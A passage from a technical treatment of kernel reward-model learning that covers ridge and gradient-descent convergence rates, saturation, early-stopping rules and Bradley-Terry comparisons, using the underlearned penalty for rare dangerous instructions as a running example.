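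The eigenvalue depends on the description as well as the frequency. If the language model represents danger strongly, with an entry of 10 instead of 1, the eigenvalue rises to 0.01 and ridge regression with λ = 0.001 keeps 91 per cent of the penalty. The feature's contribution to R at r = 1/2 drops from 500 to 5. If instead the description is an average over 50 sentences, one dangerous sentence moves the entry by only 0.02. The eigenvalue is then 0.00000004, and almost none of the penalty remains in the fitted reward. A developer can also raise the eigenvalue by collecting more dangerous responses, which in comparison data have to appear beside safe responses to the same prompt.

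### The ridge rate, step by step

With unlimited data, ridge regression would return (C + λI)⁻¹Cf*, whose weight in direction j is wⱼμⱼ/(μⱼ + λ). The missing part is λwⱼ/(μⱼ + λ). Since the data have mean square μⱼ in that direction, the squared bias is

Σ μⱼλ²wⱼ²/(μⱼ + λ)² ≤ λ² Σ wⱼ²/(μⱼ + λ).

The source condition allows the substitution wⱼ² = μⱼ^(2r)vⱼ², where the vⱼ² add up to R². The right side is then at most λ²R² times the largest value of μⱼ^(2r)/(μⱼ + λ). For r between 0 and 1/2, the product μⱼ^(2r)λ^(1−2r) is no larger than the greater of μⱼ and λ, and so no larger than their sum. The ratio is therefore at most λ^(2r−1), and

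squared bias ≤ R²λ^(2r+1).

The exponent in ridge regression's rate stops improving once the target's smoothness r exceeds 1/2. This effect is called saturation, and other spectral filters can avoid it.

Now let the scores have noise of variance τ². The noise shifts the fitted weight in direction j by a random amount, with a variance of about τ²μⱼ/(n(μⱼ + λ)²). Multiplying by μⱼ and summing over directions gives

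variance ≈ (τ²/n) Σ (μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ))² ≤ τ² df(λ)/n.

In ordinary regression with d parameters, the variance is τ²d/n, so the effective dimension plays the same role here as the number of parameters. The approximation replaces the sample covariance with C, which the standard proofs justify once n exceeds 1/λ, up to constants and logarithms.

Under the capacity condition the variance is at most of order λ^(−1/α)/n. As with the slow rate, the best order of λ makes variance and squared bias equal:

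λ^(2r+1) = λ^(−1/α)/n, which gives λ = n^(−α/(1+α(2r+1))).

Putting this λ back into the squared bias gives an error of order

n^(−α(2r+1)/(1+α(2r+1))).

With α = 2, the error falls like n^(−2/3) at r = 0 and like n^(−4/5) at r = 1/2. For 10,000 scores, λ should be about 0.002 in the first case and 0.025 in the second. If the eigenvalues are exactly 1/j², the estimator fits about 33 directions in the first case and 9 in the second. The reward is smoother at r = 1/2 and needs fewer directions, so ridge regression can use a heavier penalty and fit less noise.

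| Capacity | Exponent at r = 0 | Data needed to halve the error | Exponent at r = 1/2 | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 1/2 | 4 times | 2/3 | 2.8 times |
| α = 2 | 2/3 | 2.8 times | 4/5 | 2.4 times |
| α = 4 | 4/5 | 2.4 times | 8/9 | 2.2 times |
| α → ∞ | 1 | 2 times | 1 | 2 times |

The exponent depends only on the product α(2r + 1), so doubling α has the same effect as raising r from 0 to 1/2. In the Matérn case this product is (2t/d)(s/t) = 2s/d, and the formula reduces to the classical rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)). The kernel's smoothness t cancels because a smoother kernel has faster eigenvalue decay, but the same target is rougher relative to it. In practice a developer knows neither α nor r and chooses λ by testing on held-out data.

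Other papers state the same result in different notation, and r is the easiest symbol to misread. *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* (Wang, 2026) uses r = 1/2 for a target that only just belongs to the RKHS, which is r = 0 here.

| Work | Capacity | Source | Exponent in its own letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marteau-Ferey and colleagues; Beugnot and colleagues | α | r | α(2r+1)/(1+α(2r+1)) |
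| Caponnetto and De Vito | b = α | c = 2r + 1 | bc/(bc+1) |
| Fischer and Steinwart; Meunier and colleagues | p = 1/α | β = 2r + 1 | β/(β+p) |
| Wang | γ = 1/α | its r is r + 1/2 | 2r/(2r+γ) |

### Why no method has a better worst case

A matching lower bound comes from a set of rewards that are indistinguishable given the data. The set contains the 2^J rewards that have weight +w or −w in each of the directions J + 1 to 2J and zero weight elsewhere. The eigenvalues in these directions are all of order J^(−α), so the source condition holds for every reward in the set if Jw²J^(2rα) is of order R², which makes w² of order R²J^(−1−2rα).

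Flipping one sign changes the reward by 2w in a direction where the data have mean square J^(−α), so the average squared change is of order J^(−1−α(2r+1)). A method can determine the sign from the n scores only if n times this quantity is large compared with the noise variance. Let J be of order n^(1/(1+α(2r+1))), with a constant that keeps the product small. No method can then identify each sign much better than chance, and on average a fixed fraction of the J signs will be wrong. Together these mistakes produce a mean squared error of order J · J^(−1−α(2r+1)) = J^(−α(2r+1)), which is n^(−α(2r+1)/(1+α(2r+1))), the same rate that ridge regression achieves.

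With α = 2, r = 0 and 10,000 scores, J is about 22, so the set contains about four million rewards. The construction needs eigenvalues that fall no faster than j^(−α), because otherwise flipping a sign would change the reward less. Meunier and colleagues give both the upper and lower bounds, assuming that the eigenvalues fall neither faster nor slower than j^(−α), and the bounds agree for every r from 0 to 1/2.

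The same idea works without a power law. *Adaptive Kernel Ridge Regression with Linear Structure* (2026) describes the minimax error over rewards of norm at most 1 through the statistical dimension, the number of eigenvalues larger than the error. Ridge regression achieves this error for a broad class of kernels, including the Gaussian. If the eigenvalues are 1/j² and the error is n^(−2/3), the statistical dimension at n = 10,000 is 21, consistent with the value of J above.

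People's actual values are unlikely to be spread equally over 22 barely visible directions. Since J grows with n, no fixed reward is the worst case at every sample size, and each can be easier to learn than the minimax rate suggests. Gupta and Sivananthan (2025), in *Revisiting General Source Condition in Learning over a Hilbert Space*, build on a theorem that makes this precise. Every f* in the RKHS can be written as f* = φ(C)v for some continuous, increasing function φ with φ(0) = 0. This is the general source condition, and φ(μ) = μ^r is the special case used so far. Under mild conditions on φ, Rastogi and Sampath bound the squared bias by R²λφ(λ)², which shrinks faster than λ because φ(λ) goes to zero.

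The gain can be very small. If φ(μ) is 1/log(1/μ) for small μ, it goes to zero more slowly than any positive power of μ, so the condition does not guarantee any r above 0. The theorem shows that some smoothness is always present, but it does not identify φ for an unknown reward, and a developer would need to know φ to predict the error. Earlier proofs of optimal rates restricted the form of φ, and Gupta and Sivananthan remove those restrictions.

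### Rewards outside the RKHS

Many plausible rewards have no finite RKHS norm. For example, if raters care whether a program runs, the true reward may jump between two programs with nearly identical descriptions, which makes it far too rough for the Gaussian kernel's RKHS.

The source condition extends to such cases through negative values of r. Let eⱼ be uⱼ rescaled to have mean square 1 over the responses, and write f* = Σ cⱼeⱼ. The condition is then that Σ cⱼ²/μⱼ^(2r+1) is finite. This matches the earlier definition for r ≥ 0 and also applies for r between −1/2 and 0. As r approaches −1/2, the condition becomes little stronger than requiring f* to have a finite mean square.

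Balancing bias and variance gives the same exponent as before, but one step can fail. The variance formula holds only when n exceeds roughly 1/λ, and the balancing λ, n^(−1/(2r+1+1/α)), drops below 1/n once 2r + 1 + 1/α is less than 1. At such a small λ, a few unusual responses could dominate the fit.

The embedding condition limits the influence of any one response. It requires a power η between 1/α and 1 and a constant A such that

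Σ μⱼ^η eⱼ(x)² ≤ A² for almost every response x.

Every bounded kernel satisfies the embedding property with η = 1. The embedding index is the lower limit of the powers η for which the property holds. Wang shows how using a power η above this index relaxes the requirement on n from about 1/λ to about λ^(−η).

Matérn kernels on evenly spread data have the lowest possible index, 1/α, which improves the proven rate. For d = 2, a target with s = 1 and a kernel with t = 4, the proven rate without the embedding condition is n^(−s/t) = n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. With the condition, Fischer and Steinwart obtain n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes 4 times as much. A kernel that is much too smooth for the reward therefore does not worsen the rate, provided λ is small enough.

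Rare features are the opposite case. Suppose every response belongs to one of infinitely many categories, with frequencies proportional to 1/j², and the kernel is 1 within a category and 0 between categories. The eigenvalues μⱼ are these frequencies, so α = 2. The eigenfunction eⱼ is zero outside category j and has mean square 1, so eⱼ² = 1/μⱼ inside the category. The sum in the embedding condition therefore equals μⱼ^(η−1) in category j, which is bounded over all categories only if η = 1. A collection of ever rarer hazards can thus have the same α as a smooth reward problem but the worst possible embedding index.

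Fischer and Steinwart wrote that the best rate for targets with 2r + 1 below the embedding index had been an open problem for decades. Later work by Meunier and colleagues closed part of the gap, reporting optimal rates whenever 2r + 1 + 1/α exceeds the embedding index. Wang extends this range to a version of ridge regression that needs less computation because it approximates the kernel with randomly drawn features. For kernels with the lowest index, the range covers every r from just above −1/2 to 1/2. The general question remains unresolved when 2r + 1 + 1/α does not exceed the index. With an index of 1 and α = 2, for example, the unresolved range is r ≤ −1/4. At r = −3/8, the proven exponent is 1/4 and the lower bound rules out any exponent above 1/3, so halving the error could take anywhere from 8 to 16 times as much data.

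The embedding condition has a second use that matters more for reward models. It turns a bound on the average error into a bound on the largest error over almost all responses. For 2r + 1 > η, Fischer and Steinwart show that the square of the largest error falls like

n^(−(2r+1−η)/(2r+1+1/α)).

For α = 2 and r = 0, a Matérn kernel gives an exponent just under 1/3 for the largest error, about half the exponent for the average error. Halving the squared largest error therefore takes about 8 times as much data. With η = 1, the exponent is zero at r = 0, so the theorem does not guarantee that the largest error shrinks, but the exponent rises to 0.4 at r = 1/2. An average rate is therefore least informative about the highest-scoring response when the reward depends on rare features.

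### From a rate to a sample size

A rate such as n^(−4/5) means that the error is at most Kn^(−4/5) for some constant K once n is large enough, but it does not give the error at any particular n. Marteau-Ferey and colleagues prove a bound with explicit constants for a family of losses that includes squared loss. With α = 2, r = 1/2, and both the capacity constant and R equal to 1, the error is at most about 2,500n^(−4/5) with 90 per cent confidence. Reducing this bound to 0.01 takes 5.6 million observations, whereas a constant of 1 would require only 316. Proofs of this kind accumulate large factors, so the true requirement could be close to the lower figure, but the theorem alone cannot establish whether it is.

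The constant also depends on the reward. In the same bound, raising R from 1 to 500, its value for the dangerous instruction, multiplies the required number of observations by 22. A faster rate can also give a weaker bound at realistic sample sizes. For the dangerous instruction, the bias bound is 25λ with r = 0 and 250,000λ² with r = 1/2. The bound with r = 1/2 is smaller only when λ is below 0.0001. If λ = n^(−2/3), this requires more than a million observations.

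The threshold for "sufficiently large n" in the theorem of *Towards Optimal Sobolev Norm Rates for the Vector-Valued Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm* (2023) depends on the constants in the eigenvalue and embedding conditions, the confidence level, a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue of C, the size of the target and the chosen sequence of λ. A developer can estimate some of these from the responses, but the size of the target depends on the unknown reward.

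A rate is more useful for extrapolating from a measured error. If the excess risk is 0.04 at 10,000 observations and the exponent is 2/3, the predicted excess risk at 80,000 is 0.01. This prediction requires that the error already follows the power law at 10,000, that the exponent is right, and that the new responses come from the same distribution as the old ones.

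## Ridge, gradient descent and early stopping as spectral filters

Ridge regression controls the fit with a penalty λ. Developers who train a neural reward model by gradient descent often control it by stopping after a limited number of steps. With a fixed kernel and squared loss, both methods fit some fraction of the reward in each direction of the data, and that fraction depends only on the direction's eigenvalue.

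### Replacing the inverse of an eigenvalue

Least squares without a penalty solves Ĉf = b, where Ĉ is the covariance operator of the n training responses and b is the average of yᵢk(·, xᵢ). In a direction with eigenvalue μ, the solution is the component of b divided by μ. If μ is tiny, this division magnifies the noise in b. A spectral filter g_λ(μ) replaces 1/μ with something close to it for large eigenvalues and much smaller for small ones:

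f̂ = g_λ(Ĉ) b.

If the true weight in a direction is w, then b's component in that direction is μw plus noise. The filter scales the signal μw to μg_λ(μ)w, so a fraction 1 − μg_λ(μ) of the true weight remains unfitted.

| Estimator | Filter g_λ(μ) | Unfitted fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1/(μ + λ) | λ/(μ + λ) |
| Iterated ridge, p rounds | (1 − (λ/(μ + λ))^p)/μ | (λ/(μ + λ))^p |
| Gradient descent, T steps of size γ | (1 − (1 − γμ)^T)/μ | (1 − γμ)^T |
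| Spectral cut-off | 1/μ if μ ≥ λ, otherwise 0 | 0 if μ ≥ λ, otherwise 1 |

Iterated ridge runs ridge regression for p rounds, fitting each round after the first to the remaining residuals, and sums the fits. Spectral cut-off keeps the strong directions and discards the rest. Gradient descent starts from f = 0, and each step closes a fraction γμ of the remaining gap in a direction with eigenvalue μ. With γ = 0.5, a step closes half the gap where μ = 1 but only 0.5 per cent of it where μ = 0.01. Gradient descent therefore learns the strong directions first, and stopping early leaves the weak ones mostly unfitted.

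### Training time as the inverse of λ

For small steps, (1 − γμ)^T is close to e^(−γTμ). In a weak direction gradient descent then fits a fraction of about γTμ, while ridge regression fits about μ/λ. The two agree if

λ = 1/(γT).

Only the product γT matters, so 1,000 steps of size 0.1 and 200 steps of size 0.5 give nearly the same fit. If the step size varies, the sum of the step sizes replaces γT, as *Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu, 2013) shows. With λ = 0.01 and γT = 100, the unfitted fractions are as follows.

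| Eigenvalue μ | Ridge | Iterated ridge, 2 rounds | Gradient descent | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.8% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 25% | 37% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 91% | 83% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 98% | 99% | 100% |

Ridge regression and gradient descent fit the reward almost identically in weak directions. In strong directions, ridge regression leaves a small part of the reward unfitted, while gradient descent leaves almost none.

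At matching settings, gradient descent always fits a larger fraction of the data in each direction than ridge regression does, but with small steps the fraction is at most 1.30 times as large. Its bias is therefore smaller, and its variance, which depends on the square of the fraction, is at most 1.69 times as large. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) cites a result by Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani that, for certain signals spread over many directions, the error of suitably stopped gradient descent is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression.

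*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent's excess risk is within a constant factor of ridge regression's on every well-specified linear problem. The reverse does not hold, because ridge regression's excess risk can shrink at a slower power of n even with the best λ. The proof requires the features, after rescaling to unit spread, to be independent and to have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, up to a constant. A feature that marks one response in 10,000 takes the value 100 on that response after rescaling, so the constant in the guarantee could be very large for rewards that depend on rare features. The guarantee also allows ridge regression to have a modestly lower risk than gradient descent. In the high-dimensional setting of *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, the best penalty can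 bring the error close to the optimum, while the best stopping time does so only in degenerate cases.

The logistic loss used in actual training has no exact filter formula, but Wu and colleagues cite a weaker correspondence between gradient descent and a norm penalty that holds for every smooth convex loss. At matched settings, the two weight vectors differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) extends such comparisons to other optimisers and penalties. Actual training also uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from only part of the data. In the bounds that Wu and colleagues use for a single pass, log n/(γn) takes the place of λ, so one pass cannot match the effect of a λ far below 1/n.

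### Qualification and saturation

The qualification of a filter is the largest q for which

(unfitted fraction at μ) × μ^ν ≤ constant × λ^ν

for every ν up to q and every eigenvalue μ. For ridge regression the left side is λμ^ν/(μ + λ). At ν = 1 this is at most λ, as required. At ν = 2 and μ = 1 it is still about λ, which is far more than λ² when λ is small, so ridge regression has qualification 1. Iterated ridge has qualification p. Gradient descent and spectral cut-off satisfy the condition for every ν and so have infinite qualification, although the constant for gradient descent, (ν/e)^ν, reaches about 450,000 at ν = 10.

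The bias calculation for ridge regression carries over to any filter. The squared bias is the sum of μⱼwⱼ² times the square of the unfitted fraction. Under the source condition wⱼ² = μⱼ^(2r)vⱼ², each term is vⱼ² times the square of (unfitted fraction) × μⱼ^(r+1/2). The definition of qualification then gives

squared bias ≤ constant × R²λ^(2 min(r + 1/2, q)).

Beugnot and colleagues prove a bound of this form for iterated ridge that also covers the logistic loss. For ridge regression, the exponent of λ cannot rise above 2, which it reaches at r = 1/2. Setting λ² equal to the variance, λ^(−1/α)/n, gives λ = n^(−α/(1+2α)) and an error of order

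n^(−2α/(1+2α)),

however smooth the target is. This is saturation. With α = 2 and r = 1, ridge regression has exponent 4/5 while early-stopped gradient descent has 6/7. For an extremely smooth target, the exponent of gradient descent approaches 1 and that of ridge regression is still 4/5. The background section of Beugnot and colleagues' paper prints α/(1 + α) for saturated ridge regression, but this is the rate at r = 0 and conflicts with their own theorem.

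The first row of the table of unfitted fractions shows the cause. A smooth reward lies mostly in the strong directions, and ridge regression leaves a fraction of about λ unfitted even there. Reducing λ would fit those directions more closely but also let in noise from many weak ones. Velikanov, Panov and Yarotsky (2024) confirm in *Generalization Error of Spectral Algorithms* that part of the leading error comes from the largest eigenvalues under saturation, whereas without saturation the leading error comes from eigenvalues near λ.

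Saturation also occurs on fixed targets, not only in a worst case that changes with n. *Generalization Error Curves for Analytic Spectral Algorithms under Power-law Decay* (Li, Gan and colleagues, 2024) proves that a filter with finite qualification q has an error of at least order n^(−2qα/(1+2qα)) on every non-zero target with r + 1/2 ≥ q, for any choice of λ that tends to zero. Saturation can increase the maximum error as well as the average. *Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator* (2026) reports that, on a very smooth target, the small-step limit of gradient descent has a lower maximum error than ridge regression when λ is matched to the inverse of the training time.

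### What saturation costs at realistic sample sizes

An exponent alone doesn't show whether saturation matters at 10,000 observations. Li and colleagues derive the error itself. As before, f* = Σ cⱼeⱼ, where each eⱼ has mean square 1. Let ψⱼ be the unfitted fraction at μⱼ. With noise of variance τ², the expected squared error is approximately

Σ ψⱼ²cⱼ² + (τ²/n) Σ (1 − ψⱼ)².

The ratio of the true error to this expression tends to 1 as n grows, provided λ shrinks more slowly than n^(−α). If λ is of order n^(−α) or smaller, the error stays above a constant multiple of τ²/(log n)⁴, so it barely falls as n grows.

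The theorem needs more than the usual upper bounds. The eigenvalues must decay at the same rate as j^(−α), the noise must have the same variance for every response, and the filter must extend to a smooth function of a complex variable, which excludes spectral cut-off. For targets below the saturation point, the coefficients cⱼ must not decay too fast. Finally, the sum of the first N values of eⱼ(x)² must be at most a constant times N for every response x. Ever rarer categories violate this condition, because eⱼ² equals 1/μⱼ inside category j.

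The next table gives the formula's values for eigenvalues 1/j² and noise variance 1. The rough reward has cⱼ² = 1/j³, on the boundary of r = 0, and the smooth reward has cⱼ² = 1/j⁷, on the boundary of r = 1. Every entry uses the best λ or stopping time for that case.

| n | Rough reward, ridge | Rough reward, gradient descent | Smooth reward, ridge | Smooth reward, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
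| 1,000 | 0.0123 | 0.0117 | 0.0050 | 0.0026 |
| 10,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0026 | 0.00083 | 0.00038 |
| 100,000 | 0.00059 | 0.00056 | 0.00014 | 0.000055 |

For the rough reward, the choice of filter changes the error by about 5 per cent at every sample size. For the smooth one, ridge regression has about twice the error of gradient descent even at n = 1,000, and gradient descent needs only about 4,000 scores to match ridge regression with 10,000. The effect of the filter therefore depends much more on the roughness of the reward than on sample size. Saturation can be ignored if r is below 1/2, but it matters for a smooth reward even when the dataset is small.

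Part of the extra error may also be harmless to a reward model. With λ = 0.01, ridge regression multiplies the weight on a direction by 0.99 if its eigenvalue μ is 1 and by 0.91 if μ is 0.1. If the reward depended only on directions with equal eigenvalues, this shrinkage would rescale the scores without changing any ranking. With unequal eigenvalues, it slightly changes the relative weights of different qualities in the score.

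Switching from ridge regression to gradient descent barely helps the model learn rare features. Ridge regression with λ = 0.001 shrank the penalty for a dangerous instruction from 5 to 0.45, and gradient descent with γT = 1,000 would shrink it to 0.48. More training would raise the learned penalty, but it would also fit more noise in every other weak direction.

This judgement is harder when the descriptions are high-dimensional. *On the Saturation Effects of Spectral Algorithms in Large Dimensions* (2025) studies sample sizes that grow like a power of the input dimension d, and finds that ridge regression can saturate once r exceeds 0, rather than 1/2. A LLaMA 7B vector has d = 4,096, so d^1.5 is 262,144, a plausible size for a preference dataset. But *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* (2026) shows that ridge regression does not always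 saturate above this threshold. For example, when n is of order d^1.5 and r = 0.1, it still achieves the minimax order with a suitable λ. Since nobody knows r for human preferences in advance, the practical approach is to fit both estimators and compare them on held-out data.

### Fitting past the labels

Every filter in the first table fits between 0 and 100 per cent of the signal. Velikanov and colleagues drop this restriction and search for the fitted fraction at each eigenvalue that minimises the expected error. With noiseless labels, the best fraction can exceed 100 per cent, so the optimal estimator overshoots its training labels. This happens if r is greater than −1/(2α), a condition that every target in the RKHS meets.

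The reason is visible in their simplest model, where the inputs are n equally spaced points on a circle and the target is a sum of waves. A slow wave and certain fast waves take identical values at all n points, so the data cannot distinguish them. An estimator that passes exactly through the labels divides the observed signal among them in proportion to their eigenvalues. This makes the slow wave's coefficient slightly too small, and a negative λ corrects it by overshooting the labels. For r above 1/2, ridge regression with a negative λ achieves the lowest error to leading order. With α = 2 and n = 100, that λ is about −0.0003.

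When the labels are noisy, it is better to shrink the coefficients than to overshoot them. If the slowest wave has coefficient 1 and the noise has variance 1, the best fitted fraction at n = 100 is about 99 per cent, and this shrinkage is some thirty times larger than the overshoot that is best without noise. Velikanov and colleagues establish the overshooting result for the circle and for a model with independent Gaussian features, in both cases with eigenvalues and coefficients that follow power laws. The result might be relevant to a developer who trains on another reward model's numerical scores, which can be free of noise, but human choices are far too noisy for it to apply.

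### Deciding when to stop

The best stopping time depends on α, r and the noise, none of which a developer knows exactly. As training proceeds, the squared bias falls and the variance rises. Averyanov and Celisse (2020), in *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels*, note that stopping where the two are equal gives at most twice the lowest error on the path. Each makes up half the error at this crossing. Since the squared bias is at least this large at any earlier time and the variance is at least this large at any later time, the error never falls below half its value at the crossing. The bias depends on the unknown f*, so a practical rule has to locate the crossing indirectly.

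Raskutti and colleagues replace the bias with an upper bound. Their rule stops just before

(τ²/n) Σ min(1, γTμ̂ᵢ)

exceeds about 1/(30γT), where the μ̂ᵢ are the eigenvalues of Ĉ. The sum is a soft count of the directions fitted so far, much like the effective dimension, and 1/(γT) tracks a bound on the squared bias for targets of norm at most 1. They tested the rule on a piecewise linear target with 10 to 300 observations, repeating each simulation 10,000 times. Above 50 observations it gave a lower error than holding out half the data. But the bias bound corresponds to r = 0. The squared bias of a smoother target falls faster and meets the variance sooner, so with enough data the rule trains too long on such a target and fits unnecessary noise. Chang and Lin (2020), in *Adaptive Stopping Rule for Kernel-based Gradient Descent Algorithms*, avoid fixing r by monitoring how much the fitted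 function changes from one step to the next. They stop once the change falls below a threshold computed from the effective dimension of the sample, and prove that this gives the optimal rate for targets in the RKHS.

Other stopping rules use the training residuals. If f̂ equalled f*, the mean squared residual would be close to the noise variance, so the discrepancy principle stops training when the mean squared residual falls to that level. Random variation in the noise makes this rule imprecise. With 10,000 observations and Gaussian noise of variance 1, the mean squared noise has a standard deviation of 0.014, about five times the error of 0.0026 that gradient descent can reach on the rough reward above. Averyanov and Celisse reduce this variation by giving less weight to residuals in weak directions, where noise dominates.

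The right amount of smoothing depends on the problem, and a poor choice can stop training too soon. In *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, Nguyen and Mücke (2026) therefore require the residual to pass the test at many levels of smoothing at once. They prove that this rule reaches the minimax rate for every degree of smoothness if f* is in the RKHS and the noise variance is known or well estimated. *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle* (2026) applies the principle to stochastic gradient descent, again with a known noise level.

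The noise in a comparison depends on the reward gap between the two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the variance of a choice is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for two equally good responses and 0.10 for a reward gap of 2. A discrepancy rule would therefore require the gaps that the reward model is supposed to estimate. The developer can instead compute the average logistic loss on held-out comparisons as training proceeds and keep the version with the lowest loss, without having to know α, r, the norm of f* or the noise.

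Holding out comparisons leaves less data for training. If the error falls like n^(−2/3), holding out half the comparisons raises it by 59 per cent, but holding out a tenth raises it by only 7 per cent. A modest held-out set is often precise enough, because all the candidate versions are evaluated on the same comparisons. The logistic loss has a slope of at most 1, so if the fitted gaps of two versions differ by 0.05 (root mean square), 10,000 held-out comparisons estimate the difference in their losses with a standard error of at most 0.0005. The split should be by prompt, since comparisons that share responses would otherwise appear in both the training and held-out sets and make long training look better than it is.

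Using held-out comparisons to choose a stopping time cannot make up for missing coverage. If one response in 10,000 contains a dangerous instruction, 10,000 random comparisons include about two such responses, and the version with the lowest average loss may have learned almost none of the penalty for dangerous instructions. To choose a stopping time that accounts for this penalty, a developer needs a separate held-out set in which dangerous responses appear often, each paired with a safe response to the same prompt.

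## Learning from binary choices instead of scores

The rates for spectral filters assume that people give scores and that the estimator minimises squared loss. A comparison yields only a choice, whose probability is a nonlinear function of the reward gap. Squared loss is therefore unsuitable, and the estimator no longer has an exact filter formula. The exponents in the rates mostly stay the same, but the constants multiplying the rates can become very large.

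### Least squares on the labels

Record a choice as +1 if the person prefers x and −1 if the person prefers x′, and write Δ for the true reward gap f*(x) − f*(x′). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average label is

σ(Δ) − σ(−Δ) = tanh(Δ/2).

A developer could treat the label as a noisy measurement of the reward gap and run ridge regression, or any other spectral filter, with the difference kernel. As data accumulate, the fit approaches the function of the form f(x) − f(x′) that is closest to tanh(Δ/2) in mean square. Reward gaps add up along a chain of responses, but the values of tanh(Δ/2) do not. For responses with rewards 0, 2 and 4, the average label is 0.76 for each adjacent pair. An additive fit that matched those averages would predict 1.52 for the outer pair, where the true average is 0.96. If all three pairs are equally common, least squares gives 0.58 for each adjacent pair and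 1.15 for the outer one. Labels never exceed 1, so their average cannot be 1.15, and more comparisons do not correct the error.

The bias can even reverse a ranking. Suppose four responses to one prompt, A, B, M and Z, have rewards 4, 6, 2 and 0, and people compare only A with M, M with Z, and B with Z. Least squares with a free score for each response fits the three average labels exactly. It places A 1.52 (0.76 + 0.76) above Z but B only 0.995 above Z, so it ranks A above B even though B's reward is higher by 2. With enough data, the logistic loss recovers the correct gaps from the same comparisons.

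The problem nearly disappears when all the gaps are small, because tanh(Δ/2) is then close to Δ/2. It falls short of Δ/2 by 2 per cent at a gap of 0.5, 8 per cent at a gap of 1 and 24 per cent at a gap of 2. Least squares on responses of similar quality therefore returns roughly half the true reward, with the same ranking. Lei and Shi's kernel, which does not require a single underlying reward, could fit tanh(Δ/2) at any gap, but at a slower rate.

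### How much one comparison is worth

Fisher information measures how strongly the distribution of an observation depends on an unknown quantity. Its reciprocal is the variance that an efficient estimator achieves per observation in large samples. A score with noise variance τ² carries information 1/τ². A comparison carries information

σ′(Δ) = σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))

about the gap, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. This is at most 1/4, and its reciprocal is e^Δ + 2 + e^(−Δ), which grows exponentially with the gap.

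| Reward gap | Better response wins | Information | Equivalent noise variance | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 9.5 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 | 602 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,028 | 88,114 |

At a gap of 5, one comparison gives as much information as one numerical reading of the gap with a noise variance of about 150. Nearly all the information about a wide gap comes from upsets, the rare comparisons that the worse response wins. The standard error is about 1/√k after k upsets, so getting it down to 0.5 takes about four upsets. At a gap of 10, an upset happens once in about 22,000 comparisons. Among 10,000 comparisons of such a pair, there is a 63 per cent chance of no upsets, in which case gaps of 10 and 20 fit the data almost equally well.

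The curvature constant κ is the largest value of 1/σ′(Δ) over all pairs. Kayal and colleagues point out that if rewards range over [−5, 5], the gap Δ can reach 10, so κ exceeds 22,028.

The upper limit of 1/4 also shows that comparisons cannot have a better minimax exponent than scores. Changing a gap by δ changes the distribution of the choice by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most δ²/8, which equals the divergence from shifting the mean of a score with Gaussian noise of variance 4 by δ. The earlier lower-bound argument, in which no method could identify the signs of J weak directions, therefore also applies to comparisons, with C_Δ in place of C.

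### Why the logistic loss has no filter formula

Under squared loss, the ridge estimate solves the linear equation Ĉf + λf = b, and each eigenvector of Ĉ can be handled separately. For comparisons, the estimator minimises the average logistic loss plus (λ/2)‖f‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

λf = (1/n) Σ (1 − σ(f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′))) (φ(xᵢ) − φ(xᵢ′)),

where xᵢ is the preferred response. Each comparison has a weight that depends on f itself. The weight is 1/2 when the fitted gap is zero and almost 0 when the fit already agrees confidently with the choice. Since the fitted gap depends on all directions at once, the directions no longer separate, and no function of the eigenvalues gives the solution. Beugnot and colleagues call the spectral-filter view "inapplicable" to such losses for this reason.

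The solution is still easy to compute. Newton's method approximates the loss near the current estimate with a quadratic, minimises the quadratic by solving a weighted ridge regression, and repeats. This approximation can be poor far from the solution. Marteau-Ferey, Bach and Rudi (2019), in *Globally Convergent Newton Methods for Ill-conditioned Generalized Self-concordant Losses*, therefore start with a large λ, where the solution is close to zero, and lower λ in stages. Their algorithm reaches the optimal statistical bounds in time proportional to n·df(λ), up to logarithmic factors.

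### Self-concordance

The statistical analysis also relies on a local quadratic approximation, whose accuracy depends on how fast the curvature of the loss changes. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−t)) has second derivative σ′(t) and third derivative σ′(t)(1 − 2σ(t)), which never exceeds the second in absolute value. A loss whose third derivative is bounded by its second is called generalised self-concordant. The logarithm of the curvature therefore has a slope of at most 1 in absolute value, so changing a gap by u changes the curvature by a factor of at most e^|u|. A change of 0.1 in the gap raises or lowers the curvature by at most about 11 per cent.

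Integrating this bound gives the excess risk. If no fitted gap is wrong by more than 1, the excess logistic risk is between 0.74 and 1.44 times

½ × average of σ′(Δ)(error in the gap)².

With smaller errors the two factors approach 1. Close to f*, logistic regression therefore behaves like least squares in which each comparison has weight σ′(Δ). The operator that replaces C_Δ is the Hessian of the risk at f*,

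H = average of σ′(Δ) (φ(x) − φ(x′)) ⊗ (φ(x) − φ(x′)).

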